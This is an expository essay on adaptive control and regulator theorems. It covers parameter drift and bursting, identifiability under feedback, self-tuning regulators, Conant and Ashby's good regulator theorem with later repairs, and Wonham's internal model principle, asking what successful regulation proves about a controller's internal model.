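Even for constant inputs, the integrator contains little information about the cell's surroundings. In *Regulation without calibration*, Sepulchre, Cecconi and colleagues (2025) observe that an integrator needs no calibration. Perfect adaptation to every constant concentration therefore doesn't show that the cell has fitted any parameter to its environment.

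The integrator's memory changes with the concentration, but it records only the correction that the receptors need. In the model used by Shimizu and colleagues, attractant and methylation contribute separately to the receptors' energy balance, which determines their activity. A high concentration of a weakly binding attractant can make the same contribution as a low concentration of a strongly binding one. The same methylation level then returns the cell's activity to rest in both surroundings.

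## What happens when a new signal appears, and what test would prove more?

The undetermined parts of a model cause no error while the signals stay the same. When a new signal appears, a controller with fixed settings keeps a steady error. For example, the model with frequencies 1 and 2 leaves an error of 0.35 at frequency 3. An adaptive controller with the same model starts with the same error and then has to learn the new frequency.

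Relearning can temporarily make a correct part of the model wrong. This can happen in the idealised learner that measures the steady-state input. Suppose its parameters (θ₁, θ₂) are at (5, 4), which give frequencies 1 and 2, when the input changes from cos t to cos t + cos 3t. If the updates are slow compared with the oscillations, the parameters first move quickly to about (9.3, 3.5). The model's frequencies are then 2.99 and 0.62, so it nearly matches the new frequency, 3, but no longer includes frequency 1. In the loop used earlier, this model would leave an error of about 0.48 at frequency 1, where the error had been zero. The rest of the correction is about 100 times slower.

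### Drift and bursts

An adaptive controller can also fail when no new signal appears. Anderson (1985), in *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena*, showed that several widely used identification algorithms can produce bursts, in which a system's signals suddenly grow and then subside.

A plant with one unknown coefficient is enough to show the cycle. Let

y(t+1) = a·y(t) + u(t) + δ,

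where time advances in steps, a is unknown and δ is a small constant disturbance that the designer's model omits. The controller applies u = −ây, which would make the next output zero if the estimate â were correct and δ were absent. Its prediction is therefore always zero, and its prediction error is y(t+1) itself. The update rule adds γy(t)y(t+1) to â, where γ is a small step size. With k = a − â, the loop becomes

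y(t+1) = k(t)y(t) + δ,  k(t+1) = k(t) − γy(t)y(t+1).

While k is between −1 and 1, the output settles near δ/(1 − k). Successive outputs then have the same sign, so k falls a little at every step. A constant output does not show whether the error comes from a wrong estimate of a or from the disturbance δ, so the rule keeps raising â even though δ causes the error.

Let δ = γ = 0.1, and suppose the estimate starts at its correct value, k = 0. After about 2,300 steps, k reaches −1 and the output has shrunk from 0.1 to 0.05, so regulation improves while the model gets worse.

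When k falls below −1, the loop is unstable and the output begins to alternate in sign. These swings start very small, so k can drift well past −1 before they become noticeable. Suppose k is −1.2 when the swings reach 0.1. If we neglect δ, the equations show the swings growing to 0.66, about 13 times the quiet output, within 14 steps. Successive outputs now have opposite signs, so the same update rule raises k. The swings die away with k at about −0.78, and the drift resumes. The next burst comes after roughly 1,700 quiet steps.

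More excitation prevents the bursts. If independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 also acts on the plant, the average of y(t)y(t+1) is zero at k = 1 − √2 ≈ −0.41, so k stops drifting there, well before the loop becomes unstable.

*Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms* (Tsakalis, 1997) proves that a wide class of estimators has this weakness. Suppose a measurement equals wᵀθ* + d, where w is a known signal, θ* contains the true parameters and d is a disturbance. For any wrong parameters θ₀, the disturbance d = wᵀ(θ₀ − θ*) makes the data fit θ₀ exactly, and this disturbance is tiny if w is small enough. An estimator that converges on exact data will then converge to θ₀. When w later becomes large in the direction of θ₀ − θ*, the prediction error becomes large too. Its worst-case size depends on the size of w and the range of parameters the designer allows, and does not vanish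 as the disturbance shrinks.

One partial remedy is a dead zone, which stops the updates while the error is small. It keeps small disturbances from moving the estimates, but it cannot protect against slow changes in the plant. During a quiet period, the true parameters can move in a direction that the signals don't excite. Tsakalis calls the estimator "blind" to such a shift, which causes an error only when the excitation changes.

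### The margin that exponential convergence gives

Persistent excitation protects against drift by pulling the estimates back towards their true values, and a stronger pull gives more protection. Suppose a parameter error p obeys p' = −αp, with α positive, so that it decays exponentially. If a disturbance of size at most D is added to the right-hand side, p stays within D/α of zero in the long run.

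Now let p' = −p/(1 + p²). This error also tends to zero from every starting value, but the pull toward zero never exceeds ½ and weakens as p grows past 1. A constant disturbance of 0.1 drives p to infinity from any start above 9.9, and a disturbance of 0.6 does so from every start.

Jenkins and colleagues make the same distinction for adaptive systems in general. If convergence is exponential at a rate that holds for all starting values, the errors end up in a region whose size is proportional to the disturbance. If convergence is only uniformly asymptotic, even from all starting values, the errors are not guaranteed to stay bounded. Model reference adaptive control can fall into this weaker class, since it has no uniform rate of convergence.

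Nothing corrects a parameter error in an unexcited direction. It obeys p' = 0 when undisturbed, so even a very small constant disturbance makes it drift steadily.

### Why good regulation removes the data for learning

Consider a plant with two unknown coefficients,

y(t+1) = a·y(t) + b·u(t) + n(t+1),

where n is noise that is independent from step to step. The true pair (a, b) is (0.8, 0.4), but the controller's estimate is (2, 1). The aim is minimum variance control, which keeps the output's variance as small as possible. The best feedback makes the predicted next output zero, so u = −(a/b)y. For both pairs this is u = −2y, and

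0.8y − 0.4 · 2y = 0,  2y − 1 · 2y = 0.

In this loop, the true and estimated models both predict zero at every step and leave the same residual, the noise, so no amount of data from the loop can distinguish them. But for y = 0 and u = 1, the true model predicts a next output of 0.4, while the estimated model predicts 1.

The noise keeps changing y, but u always changes in fixed proportion to y. The data therefore determine only a − 2b, and every pair (a, b) with a = 2b fits. For plants with many state variables, *On Adaptive Linear-Quadratic Regulators* (2018) shows the corresponding limit that, under a fixed linear feedback u = Lx, one can learn at most the matrix A + BL from observing the states.

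An adaptive controller's feedback gain varies at first, which provides some information about a and b separately. *Augmented RBMLE-UCB Approach for Adaptive Control of Linear Quadratic Systems* (2022) describes how the gain converges as the estimates do, exploration stops, and the controller identifies only the plant's behaviour under the final gain.

### Self-tuning regulators

A well-known algorithm would produce this same wrong estimate. *On Self-Tuning Regulators* (Åström and Wittenmark, 1973) analyses a controller that fits a model by least squares and applies the minimum variance feedback for that model. *Self-Tuning Regulators* (Åström, 1975) works through the simplest version, which sets b to 1 and estimates only a.

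For the plant above, suppose that the algorithm holds the feedback at u = −ky while it collects a long record. Then

y(t+1) − u(t) = (0.8 + 0.6k)y(t) + n(t+1),

so least squares gives â = 0.8 + 0.6k, which becomes the next gain. Starting from zero, the gains are 0.8, 1.28, 1.57 and so on, with limit 2. The algorithm ends with the pair (2, 1) and the best possible feedback. The actual algorithm updates at every step, but it has the same limit if it converges.

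The estimate can compensate for a feature that the model lacks. If the noise is instead n(t+1) + 0.3n(t), successive disturbances are correlated, and the best feedback is u = −2.75y, which reduces the output to n(t). According to Åström's analysis, the algorithm finds this gain if it converges to a stable loop. An unbiased estimate of a/b would be 2, which would give worse regulation. Åström and Wittenmark prove more generally that if the estimates converge, the feedback is the minimum variance one. They call this "somewhat surprising" because the least-squares estimate is biased.

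Åström compares the algorithm to integral control, except that the self-tuner removes the correlation between successive outputs instead of the error. By 1975, self-tuning regulators were controlling paper machines and an ore crusher, and one had steered a supertanker for more than a year.

### When the wrong model makes control worse

Borkar and Varaiya (1979), in *Adaptive control of Markov chains, I*, study the same problem for a system that moves randomly between states, with probabilities that depend on the control action and an unknown parameter. The parameter has finitely many possible values, each with a prescribed control law. At every step, the controller finds the value that makes the data most likely and applies the control law prescribed for that value. They prove that the estimate converges to a value whose predicted probabilities are correct under its own control law. Its predictions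 for other actions can be wrong.

An earlier result by Mandl guaranteed that the controller would find the true parameter, but only if any two candidate models make different predictions for every state and action. Mete, Sheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic World Models*, point out that even a choice between slot machines violates this condition. Suppose one machine pays 0.5 on average and another pays 0.7, but the current estimate for the better one is 0.4. A player who always chooses the machine with the higher estimate will never play the better machine again, and so will never correct the estimate.

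In the self-tuning example, the wrong estimate did no harm. *Tuning of Gaussian Stochastic Control Systems* (van Schuppen, 1994) analyses when this happens by comparing three loops: the true plant with its best controller, the true plant with the controller for the estimated model, and the estimated model with that same controller. Successful identification makes the outputs of the last two statistically identical. For minimum variance control and pole placement (which prescribes how fast the loop settles), this match is enough to make the second loop perform as well as the first. It is not enough for linear quadratic control, which also penalises control effort. Van Schuppen conjectures that the match is enough exactly when the value of the objective can be determined from the loop's output.

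In the plant with (a, b) = (0.8, 0.4), for example, feedback u = −ky multiplies the output by 0.8 − 0.4k at each step, apart from noise. Under minimum variance control, every estimated model predicts a multiplier of zero. If the prediction matches the data, the true multiplier is also zero, so k must be 2.

Suppose the aim is now to minimise the average of y² + u². The best multiplier is no longer zero, and its value depends on a and b. Each estimate in the table matches all the data that its own feedback generates, and each gain is optimal for the estimate in its row. The cost is in units of the noise variance.

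| Estimate (a, b) | Gain k | Multiplier, predicted and actual | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.4), the truth | 0.48 | 0.61 | 1.95 |
| (0.98, 0.66) | 0.70 | 0.52 | 2.04 |
| (0.74, 0.17) | 0.25 | 0.70 | 2.08 |
| (0.8, 0) | 0 | 0.80 | 2.78 |

In the last row, the estimated model gives the control signal no effect, so the controller never uses the signal and never gets evidence that it works. The resulting cost is 42% above the minimum. *Statistical Learning Theory for Control* (2022) gives a general form of this result: if the optimal loop's multiplier (or matrix) is not zero, some change in the parameters cannot be detected in the data but requires a different feedback.

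*Adaptive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (Campi and Kumar, 1998) explains why all the wrong estimates in the table have a higher optimal cost than the true plant. If an estimate fits the data produced under its own optimal feedback, the cost it predicts equals the real plant's cost under that feedback, which can't be lower than the true minimum. The data will therefore contradict an estimate whose optimal cost is too low, but an estimate whose optimal cost is too high can persist.

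Campi and Kumar correct this by adding to the least-squares criterion a penalty proportional to each candidate's optimal cost. The penalty's weight grows without limit, but more slowly than the logarithm of time, so it does not outweigh the data. They prove that the resulting controller achieves the minimum long-run cost. But the controller may not find the true model. In the minimum variance example, (0.8, 0.4) and (2, 1) have the same optimal cost, so they receive the same penalty.

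Mete and colleagues apply the idea to reinforcement learning agents that learn a world model from their own experience and train their behaviour inside it. They add a term that shifts the model's predictions towards higher rewards. On a set of Atari games, this raises the DreamerV3 agent's average score from 97% to 153% of the human level.

### Tests that would prove more

The most direct way to test an estimate is to add a probing signal to the control. With u = −2y + v, where v is +0.1 or −0.1 at random, the plant gives y(t+1) = 0.4v(t) + n(t+1), whereas the model (2, 1) predicts v(t). If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, estimating b with a standard error of 0.1 takes 10,000 steps, and probing raises the output's variance by only 0.16%. A probe ten times as large takes only 100 steps but raises the variance by 16%.

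Campi and Kumar describe how to probe without permanently worsening regulation, by making the probes small enough or by opening the feedback loop only occasionally. In principle, a dual controller balances regulation and learning optimally, but Prandini notes that designers can compute it only in a few simple cases. Even a thorough probe determines the parameters only within the assumed form of the model, and reveals little about frequencies that the probe doesn't contain.

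A test can change the feedback law instead of adding a probe. If the gain in the example changes from 2 to 1, the true multiplier becomes 0.4, while the model (2, 1) predicts 1. About a hundred steps are enough to distinguish the two. The equations from the two gains, a − 2b = 0 and a − b = 0.4, give the true pair. During the test, the output's variance is 19% higher than with a gain of 2.

But a new feedback law can be dangerous if the model is wrong. Suppose the plant is really (2, 1) and the estimate is (0.8, 0.4). If the estimate were right, switching the control off would be safe, because the output would shrink to 0.8 times its previous value at each step. In reality, it would double at each step. Anderson (2005) warns in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* that an identified model is valid only for a restricted range of controllers, and that a change suggested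 by an adaptive algorithm may make the loop unstable.

Trials from many initial states of the exosystem test the internal model rather than the model of the plant. If the plant is linear and the controller has fixed settings, the final error depends linearly on the exosystem's initial state, w(0). The exosystem in the heater example has five state components, so five trials from linearly independent initial states determine the final error for every other initial state. However, the experimenter must be able to set the environment's state, and the trials don't test signals outside the assumed exosystem.

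Success in separate trials proves less about an adaptive controller than about one with fixed settings. An adaptive controller with a single adjustable oscillator can learn frequency 1 in one trial and frequency 3 in the next, but it cannot cancel both at once. An experimenter can test what the controller has stored, rather than what it can learn, by freezing its parameters before applying a new signal. The results for fixed settings then apply.

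Inspecting the controller does not disturb regulation. An engineer can calculate the model's frequencies from its coefficients, even if an oscillator is at rest. To do this, the engineer needs the controller's equations and must know which part of the controller is the model. Inspection alone cannot show that the model is correct, since the pair (2, 1) looks as plausible as (0.8, 0.4).

An inspector can tell from the controller's data which parts of an estimate to trust, without knowing the true parameters, as long as the model has the right form. Campi and Kumar call a direction unexcited if the squared component of (y, u) in that direction has a finite sum over all time. With u = −2y, every data point lies along (1, −2), so the perpendicular direction (2, 1) is unexcited. The estimate's error, (2, 1) − (0.8, 0.4) = (1.2, 0.6), lies in this direction. Campi and Kumar cite a theorem that,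 for almost all true parameter values, the final least-squares error lies entirely in the unexcited directions.

### When none of the candidate models is right

The assumption that the true model is among the candidates often fails in practice. Bernard, Bin and Marconi's *Adaptive Output Regulation via Nonlinear Luenberger Observer-based Internal Models and Continuous-Time Identifiers* presents a regulator that doesn't need it. The controller passes its own control signal through a stable filter with state η. For the class of nonlinear plants the paper considers, an earlier theorem guarantees that the steady-state input is some function γ(η), but gives no practical way to calculate γ.

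The designer therefore chooses a family of functions, such as linear functions, wavelets or neural networks. An identifier uses data from the running loop to select the member that best predicts the control signal from η. Bernard and colleagues prove a bound on the final regulated error. The bound depends on how well the best member predicts the signals that would occur under perfect regulation, and it is zero if the family contains γ.

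*Approximate Nonlinear Regulation via Identification-Based Adaptive Internal Models* (Bin, Bernard and Marconi, 2020) proves similar results for plants with several outputs and for identifiers that update at discrete times. In both designs, the regulated error can be small even if every candidate is wrong. The guarantee also covers only the trajectory the exosystem follows. If the exosystem starts from another state, a different member of the family may be best, and its prediction error may be larger.

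## Does the good regulator theorem prove more?

The results so far apply to particular classes of plants and signals. Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem assumes neither linear equations nor an exosystem, but it proves less about a regulator's contents than the internal model principle does. It shows that the simplest of the best regulators respond to each state of the system in a fixed way. Because its assumptions are so general, people often cite it for the claim that successful regulation requires a model. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a critique of computational theories of mind, grants that the theorem makes internal models necessary for regulation but denies that it has any bearing on consciousness.

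### What Conant and Ashby proved

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, analyse regulation as a single event. The system is in state S with probability p(S). The regulator gives a response R, possibly at random, with probability p(R|S). State and response together determine the outcome, Z = ψ(R, S). In one of their examples, a hunter shoots at a pheasant. S is the state of the bird and the gun, R is what happens in the hunter's brain, and Z is where the shot goes.

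They call regulation successful if it minimises the entropy of the outcome,

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z).

Entropy measures unpredictability. It is zero if the same outcome always occurs, and one bit if two outcomes are equally likely.

The proof uses the fact that entropy falls when probability moves from a less likely outcome to a more likely one. Suppose a regulator sometimes responds to a state s with r, which leads to outcome a, and sometimes with r′, which leads to a different outcome b. If a is at least as likely as b overall, then always responding to s with r would lower the entropy, so the regulator was not optimal. An optimal regulator can therefore choose at random only between responses that lead to the same outcome. Conant and Ashby regard such randomness as unnecessary complexity and remove it. The simplest optimal regulator is then a function h from states to responses, R = h(S).

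*A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (Harwood, 2024) illustrates this with three equally likely states and three responses. The table gives the outcomes.

| Response | State s₁ | State s₂ | State s₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ |
| r₂ | z₃ | z₁ | z₂ |
| r₃ | z₂ | z₁ | z₁ |

A regulator that tosses a coin between r₁ and r₂ in state s₁, and responds to s₂ with r₂ and to s₃ with r₃, gets z₁ five times in six and z₃ otherwise. The outcome's entropy is 0.65 bits. Always choosing r₁ in state s₁ reduces it to zero.

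In state s₂, both r₂ and r₃ lead to z₁, so two deterministic regulators always produce z₁.

| Regulator | Response to s₁ | Response to s₂ | Response to s₃ | What the response reveals about the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | r₁ | r₂ | r₃ | 1.58 bits |
| B | r₁ | r₃ | r₃ | 0.92 bits |

Regulator A's response identifies the state. Regulator B responds to s₂ and s₃ in the same way, so its "model" merges them. Both regulators meet Conant and Ashby's definition of a simplest optimal regulator, and the theorem gives no reason to expect one rather than the other.

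The responses (r₃, r₁, r₂) are also optimal, although they always produce z₂. An outcome with low entropy is predictable but may not be desirable. Harwood repeats Daniel Scholten's example of a thermostat that reliably keeps a room at 350 °F, where the temperature has very low entropy.

### The theorem and the title

Conant and Ashby's title refers to "every good regulator", but they acknowledge that some optimal regulators, those with unnecessary randomness, are not models. The abstract also states that the regulator must be "isomorphic" with the system, which normally means that their structures match perfectly. Their definition requires only that some function turns the system's behaviour into the regulator's. *Thoughts on the Good Regulator Theorem* (2022) points out that a constant function is then "isomorphic" to everything. If one response leads to the same outcome in every state,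 a regulator that always gives this response is optimal, and its behaviour reveals nothing about the system.

The function h also predicts nothing. A note about reinforcement learning, *good regulator theorem* (2021), identifies h with a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each state. In reinforcement learning, a model gives the probabilities of the next state for every combination of state and action. By Conant and Ashby's definition, even "model-free" methods, which learn a policy without learning these probabilities, produce a model.

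The regulator also doesn't have to store anything. In the theorem, it receives the system's state directly, like the heater controller that passes on a sensor's reading of the heat loss. That controller counts as a model of the loss, but it contains nothing that could determine the required power if the sensor failed. Wentworth (2021) likewise objects in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that a regulator that just passes on its input would count as a model of an arbitrarily complex system.

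Conant and Ashby preferred regulators that respond to the cause of a disturbance. They argued that error feedback is inferior because the regulator can act only after some error has occurred, so the entropy of the outcome can never reach zero. The heater with integral control has some error at first, but the error then tends to zero because the integrator stores the correction. The theorem doesn't account for this kind of memory because it considers one event at a time.

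### Probable states and excited modes

A state with probability zero contributes nothing to the entropy, so the response to it can be anything. If s₃ never occurs in Harwood's example, all three responses to it are optimal. If s₃ did occur, r₃ would still produce z₁, but r₁ would produce z₃ and r₂ would produce z₂. The undetermined response is like an unexcited oscillator with the wrong frequency. A rare state is like a weak mode, since an error that occurs once in a thousand events raises the entropy from zero to only about 0.01 bits.

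The two results differ, however, in what success in one case implies about others. Under the internal model principle, if a stable linear loop with fixed settings has zero error for a sinusoid of one amplitude, its controller contains an oscillator at that frequency, which can also cancel every other amplitude and phase. The good regulator theorem assumes no relation between states, so a correct response to s₁ implies nothing about the response to s₂.

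The optimal regulator can also depend on how probable each state is, whereas the frequencies that a linear controller must contain depend only on which modes are excited, not on their amplitudes. Suppose that s₁ always leads to outcome a and s₂ always leads to b, while in s₃ the regulator can produce either. Entropy is lowest if it produces whichever is already more likely, so the optimal response to s₃ changes when s₂ becomes more probable than s₁, even though all three states still occur. Harwood's statement that the probabilities never affect the optimal regulator is true of the example with three states and three responses, but not in general. Conant and Ashby note that h changes with p(S).

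Finally, excitation is a property of the signal that actually occurs, whereas p(S) describes long-run frequencies. A state can have positive probability and still be missing from an observer's records, in which case the records provide no evidence about the response to it.

### Wentworth's repair

Wentworth changes the problem in two steps. In the first, the regulator receives an observation X instead of the state S, and it aims to maximise expected utility, the average value of the outcome. The information X gives about the state is the posterior P(S|X), the probability of each state given the observation. Two observations with the same posterior pose the same decision problem, so a regulator without unnecessary variation responds to both in the same way. Its response is therefore a function of the posterior.

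In *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, Harwood (2025) proves a matching result for minimum entropy and stresses that both results are behavioural. They show that the regulator acts as if it calculated the posterior, but not that it does so internally.

The second step adds a memory. The regulator receives X and stores a summary, M. It then receives a second input, Y, which determines the game, meaning how its response and the state affect the outcome. Its response can depend only on M and Y. Wentworth assumes that the regulator plays every game optimally and that M contains as little information as possible.

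The argument depends on the games being varied enough that, for any two observations with different posteriors, at least one game requires different responses. M must then differ between the two observations, because otherwise the regulator would respond identically in that game and one response would be wrong. Two observations with the same posterior have the same optimal responses in every game, so a minimal M does not distinguish them. The possible contents of M therefore correspond one to one with the posteriors.

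Suppose that X is a barometer reading and S is whether it will rain tomorrow. Each game is a bet that wins 1 − c if it rains and loses c if it does not. If the probability of rain is q, accepting the bet gains

q(1 − c) − (1 − q)c = q − c

on average, so the regulator should accept whenever q is greater than c.

| Barometer reading | Probability of rain | Bet with c = 0.5 | Bet with c = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
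| low | 0.9 | accept | accept |
| medium | 0.6 | accept | decline |
| high | 0.2 | decline | decline |

If the bet with c = 0.5 is the only game, the memory has to separate only the high reading from the other two. It can store just "accept" or "decline", which is a decision made in advance rather than a model of the weather. If the second bet is added, the memory must distinguish all three readings. But if that bet never takes place, merging the low and medium readings does no harm, just as a wrong frequency does no harm while its mode is unexcited.

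Even with both bets, the memory needs only three labels. The same labels and decisions would be optimal if the probabilities were 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1. The regulator's behaviour after a medium reading is consistent with any probability between 0.5 and 0.75. Bets at more prices would narrow this range.

The conclusion also depends on the premise that memory is minimal. Otherwise, a regulator could store the exact barometer reading and play just as well. Optimal play in varied games shows that the memory contains enough information to determine the posterior, but only the limit on memory rules out storing the observation itself.

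The stored posterior is also not a world model that predicts the effects of actions. In Wentworth's setup, the regulator's response does not affect S, and the rules of each game are not part of M. The regulator must respond correctly under those rules, but the theorem does not describe how it represents them.

### The replies on LessWrong

Wentworth published the repair on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, where one commenter thought it gave a fairly rigorous argument that neural networks trained on very complex, open-ended tasks will build and use internal models. To apply the theorem to a network, one would have to show that the network performs optimally, that storing information carries a penalty, and that its tasks distinguish the relevant posteriors. A complex environment does not guarantee the last condition, because the tasks may depend on only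 a few of the environment's features.

*Thoughts on the Good Regulator Theorem* is more dismissive. It calls the original theorem correct but trivial, and rejects the conclusion that a model is necessary. Its counterexample is a system whose state does not affect the outcome. An optimal action then need not depend on the state, in which case the state cannot be recovered from the action. But the post wrongly claims that every optimal regulator, not just the simplest ones, is a function of the system's state. In Harwood's example, a regulator that tosses a coin between r₂ and r₃ in state s₂ is optimal but is not a function of the state.

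*Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* argues that an agent can maximise expected utility with a model of only the outcomes that matter. Even that can be more than it needs, since it only has to know how much utility each policy would give. This explains how model-free reinforcement learning can succeed. The post treats the internal model principle as a special case, in which the controller must model only the parts of the reference signal that affect whether the error vanishes. Wentworth commented that this was the right view of the original theorem and, at least to some extent, of the repaired one.

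A commenter on Harwood's 2025 post doubted that the theorem is about regulation at all, because it doesn't include time, it ignores where the outcome settles, and the regulator never observes the outcome. The commenter argued that a room thermostat regulates without modelling anything and falls outside the theorem. *From Maps to Metabolism* instead uses the thermostat as an example of a regulator that contains a model. The two disagree about what to call a model, not about how a thermostat works.

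Harwood replied that the theorem is a toy model and probably useless for most practical control engineering. Harwood finds it interesting for the theory of agents, because narrowing the range of outcomes is often necessary, though not sufficient, for reaching a goal. Harwood referred the commenter to the internal model principle for systems that operate continuously over time.

### The Algorithmic Regulator

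*The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) replaces both the function h and the posterior with a measure of shared information. The world W and the regulator R are deterministic computer programs that exchange signals for a fixed number of steps. Their interaction produces a record x, such as a list of temperatures or errors. The complexity K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x, so a regular record has lower complexity than a random one.

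Ruffini compares the record with the regulator on to the record with it off. The regulator is good if the gap

Δ = K(x_off) − K(x_on)

is positive. It contains a model of the world if the shared information

M(W:R) = K(W) + K(R) − K(W, R)

is positive, where K(W, R) is the length of the shortest joint description. In other words, knowing the regulator must make the world shorter to describe. The definition does not require a copy of the exosystem, and the shared information can concern the plant alone.

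The main theorem assigns probabilities to possible explanations of the record. Before any observation, each additional bit in a program halves its probability. After the observation of x_on, a pair of programs that produces it has probability of about 2 to the power K(x_on) − K(W, R). The world's program must be at least about as long as K(x_off), because running it without the regulator produces x_off. Combining these facts gives

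P(W, R | x_on) ≤ C · 2^(M(W:R) − Δ − K(R)) ≤ C · 2^(M(W:R) − Δ),

where C is a constant. Ruffini concludes that a large gap makes explanations with little shared information exponentially unlikely.

The theorem doesn't require linearity, stability, error feedback or exact regulation. It covers an on/off thermostat that makes the temperature cycle around the desired value and therefore has no internal model in the control engineer's sense. But it gives little information about the regulators in earlier sections. If a constant heat loss leaves Boyd's plate one unit too cold, the temperature record without control is already simple, so the gap is small even though integral control removes the error completely. Ruffini therefore advises choosing a record that is not simple when the regulator is off.

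Ruffini notes that a simple record does not prove that the world and the regulator share information. A positive gap in a single run does not prove it either, since the world and the regulator may fit together by chance. Ruffini also argues that a good regulator behaves as if it had an objective and a planner, but presents this as a description of its behaviour, not a claim about its parts.

But the conclusion about large gaps is stronger than the inequality supports. A regulator cannot share more information than it contains, so M(W:R) is at most about K(R). The first bound above then gives every pair with gap Δ a probability of at most about 2^(−Δ), whether or not its programs share information. A large gap therefore makes each individual pair improbable, but it is not specific evidence against pairs that share little information.

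A variant of one of Ruffini's examples shows the problem. The world prints only zeros if the regulator's first signal is 1, and otherwise prints a stored random string of a million bits. A regulator that always sends 1 creates a gap of about a million bits, yet its program is so short that it can share only a few bits with the world. This explanation is not unlikely given both records, because any world that prints the random string when the regulator is off must contain about a million bits, so no rival explanation can be much shorter. Its probability stays above a fixed level however long the string is.

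Ruffini also recommends looking for large gaps across many tasks. This would be a harder test for this regulator, because always sending 1 works only in worlds that respond to that signal. As with Wentworth's games, the strength of the evidence would depend on how much the required responses differ between tasks.

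## Is the certified structure a model, or only describable as one?

The general version of the internal model principle mentioned earlier includes time, which Conant and Ashby's theorem leaves out. In *Towards an Abstract Internal Model Principle*, Wonham (1976) proved an early form of this general version for abstract automata, which are sets of states with rules for moving between them. He showed that a successful controller moves in step with the system it regulates. But two things can move in step without either being a model of the other in the ordinary sense.

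### Three conditions and a short proof

Suppose that the heat loss d from a room cycles through the levels 0, 1 and 2, changing at every step. A controller sets the heating to one of the same levels, c, and the error is e = c − d. At each step, the controller replaces c with

c − e + 1,

counting 3 as 0. Since c − e = d, the new heating level always equals the new heat loss, and the error vanishes after one step from any start.

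The state of the whole system is the pair (d, c). There are nine such pairs, and the error is zero in three of them: (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). Call this set V. The theorem has three main conditions, which Harwood's explanation of the principle sets out without technical notation:

- Regulation: the system stays in a set V of good states.
- Autonomy: while the system is in a good state, the controller's next state depends only on its present state. In the example, e is then zero and the rule is simply c + 1.
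- Detectability: different states in V lead to different sequences of controller states.

Suppose two different states in V had the same controller state. By autonomy, the next controller state would also be the same for both. Both trajectories would stay in V, so this would hold at every step, and the two sequences of controller states would be identical. This contradicts detectability, so within V each controller state occurs with only one state of the whole system.

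Write α for the rule that updates the whole system and γ for the function that reads off the controller's state. Autonomy gives the controller an update rule of its own, α_C, with

α_C(γ(x)) = γ(α(x)) for every x in V.

Someone who knows the controller's present state can therefore calculate the state of the whole system now and at every later step. In this sense, the controller is a model of the system.

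A commenter on Harwood's post thought the theorem assumes its own conclusion. Harwood largely agreed, but added that Wonham's substantive claim is that working controllers naturally meet the theorem's conditions. Wonham supports this claim for one condition, autonomy, by deriving autonomy from robustness. Suppose perfect regulation survives changes in the exosystem and plant that are varied enough to combine a given controller state with every state of the other two. In Wonham's setting, the controller's next state is then the same for all these combinations, so it can depend only on the controller's own state.

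### What the match leaves out

The match covers only V, which in the example contains three of the nine possible states. The conditions above don't require the controller to bring the system into V. A controller that counts 0, 1, 2 and never reads the error meets all three conditions, but if it starts one level too high, it stays one level too high forever. Wonham's 2018 version excludes this controller by requiring the system to reach V from every initial state, but its conclusion still concerns only the states in V.

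V can also cover much less than the environment can do. The states that occur in a single perfectly regulated run form a set that the system never leaves, so an observer can use them as V. The observer then learns nothing from the match about modes that the run did not excite.

Detectability imposes a second limit. Suppose the air in the room alternates between dry and damp, with no effect on the heat loss. The settled system now has six states and the controller still has three, so detectability fails. Harwood treats detectability as a rule for labelling states, under which two states count as one if they lead to the same controller behaviour forever. Merging "dry" and "damp" leaves three states, which match the controller's three, but the controller is then a model of the heat loss only.

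In an extreme case, one heating level is always right and the controller never changes. The whole environment then merges into one state, which the controller matches trivially. Harwood acknowledges this case but notes that many systems don't reduce to it.

### Harwood's verdict for agent foundations

Researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are, look for selection theorems, which would prove that any system selected for a certain behaviour has a certain internal structure. In *Seven ways to Improve the Internal Model Principle*, Harwood (2025) asks whether Wonham's result shows that anything that behaves like an agent must contain a world model. Harwood considers the proof correct but "not very helpful" for this purpose, because its conditions are neither necessary nor sufficient for behaving like an agent.

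They are not necessary because a capable controller may keep responding to observations while it stays in good states. For example, Baltieri and colleagues describe a controller that must keep a noisy system within a margin around its target. It has to react to the noise, so it never runs by itself. If the environment is random, no deterministic controller that runs by itself can stay matched to it.

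Harwood imagines two accurate clocks, one in Aberystwyth and one in Brighton, to show that the conditions are not sufficient. Each clock's state can be inferred from the other's, so under these conditions each counts as a model of the other. But moving the hands of the Brighton clock does not change the Aberystwyth clock, whereas Harwood expects an agent's world model to change when the world does.

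If the heat loss skips a level, the controller that only counts stays out of step, as a clock would, but the controller that subtracts the error is brought back into step by the error that appears. The theorem doesn't distinguish between the two controllers, because it describes only what happens while the error is zero.

Harwood also points out that an agent has to steer from bad states to good ones, which seems to require a model of the bad states too. Still, Harwood prefers this notion of a model to the one in the good regulator theorem, because the controller's states follow the environment's changes. Wonham says that the principle represents "only a primitive 'intelligence'" and that questions about adaptation and learning remain open.

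### Beliefs that an observer ascribes

Baltieri and colleagues relate the principle to Bayesian reasoning, in which a system has beliefs about something hidden and revises them as evidence arrives. They define a model by a function μ that maps each system state to a model state. The function must reach every model state, and it must respect the updates of both the system and the model, as γ does in the equation above. Several system states may share a model state, so this definition doesn't require detectability.

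Reversing μ turns each model state into a belief, namely the set of all system states that μ assigns to it. In the room with changing humidity, controller state 1 becomes the belief that heat loss is at level 1 and the air is either dry or damp. One step later, the belief is that heat loss is at level 2 and the air is either dry or damp.

Baltieri and colleagues prove that these beliefs change consistently with Bayesian filtering, a method for tracking a hidden state that changes over time. Their version lists possibilities without assigning them probabilities. It is very limited, because observations never affect the beliefs and the beliefs for different controller states never overlap. The interpretation also uses a blurred version of the system's dynamics, which discards every detail the model does not distinguish. In the example, dry air is always followed by damp air, but the blurred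 dynamics allow either to come next.

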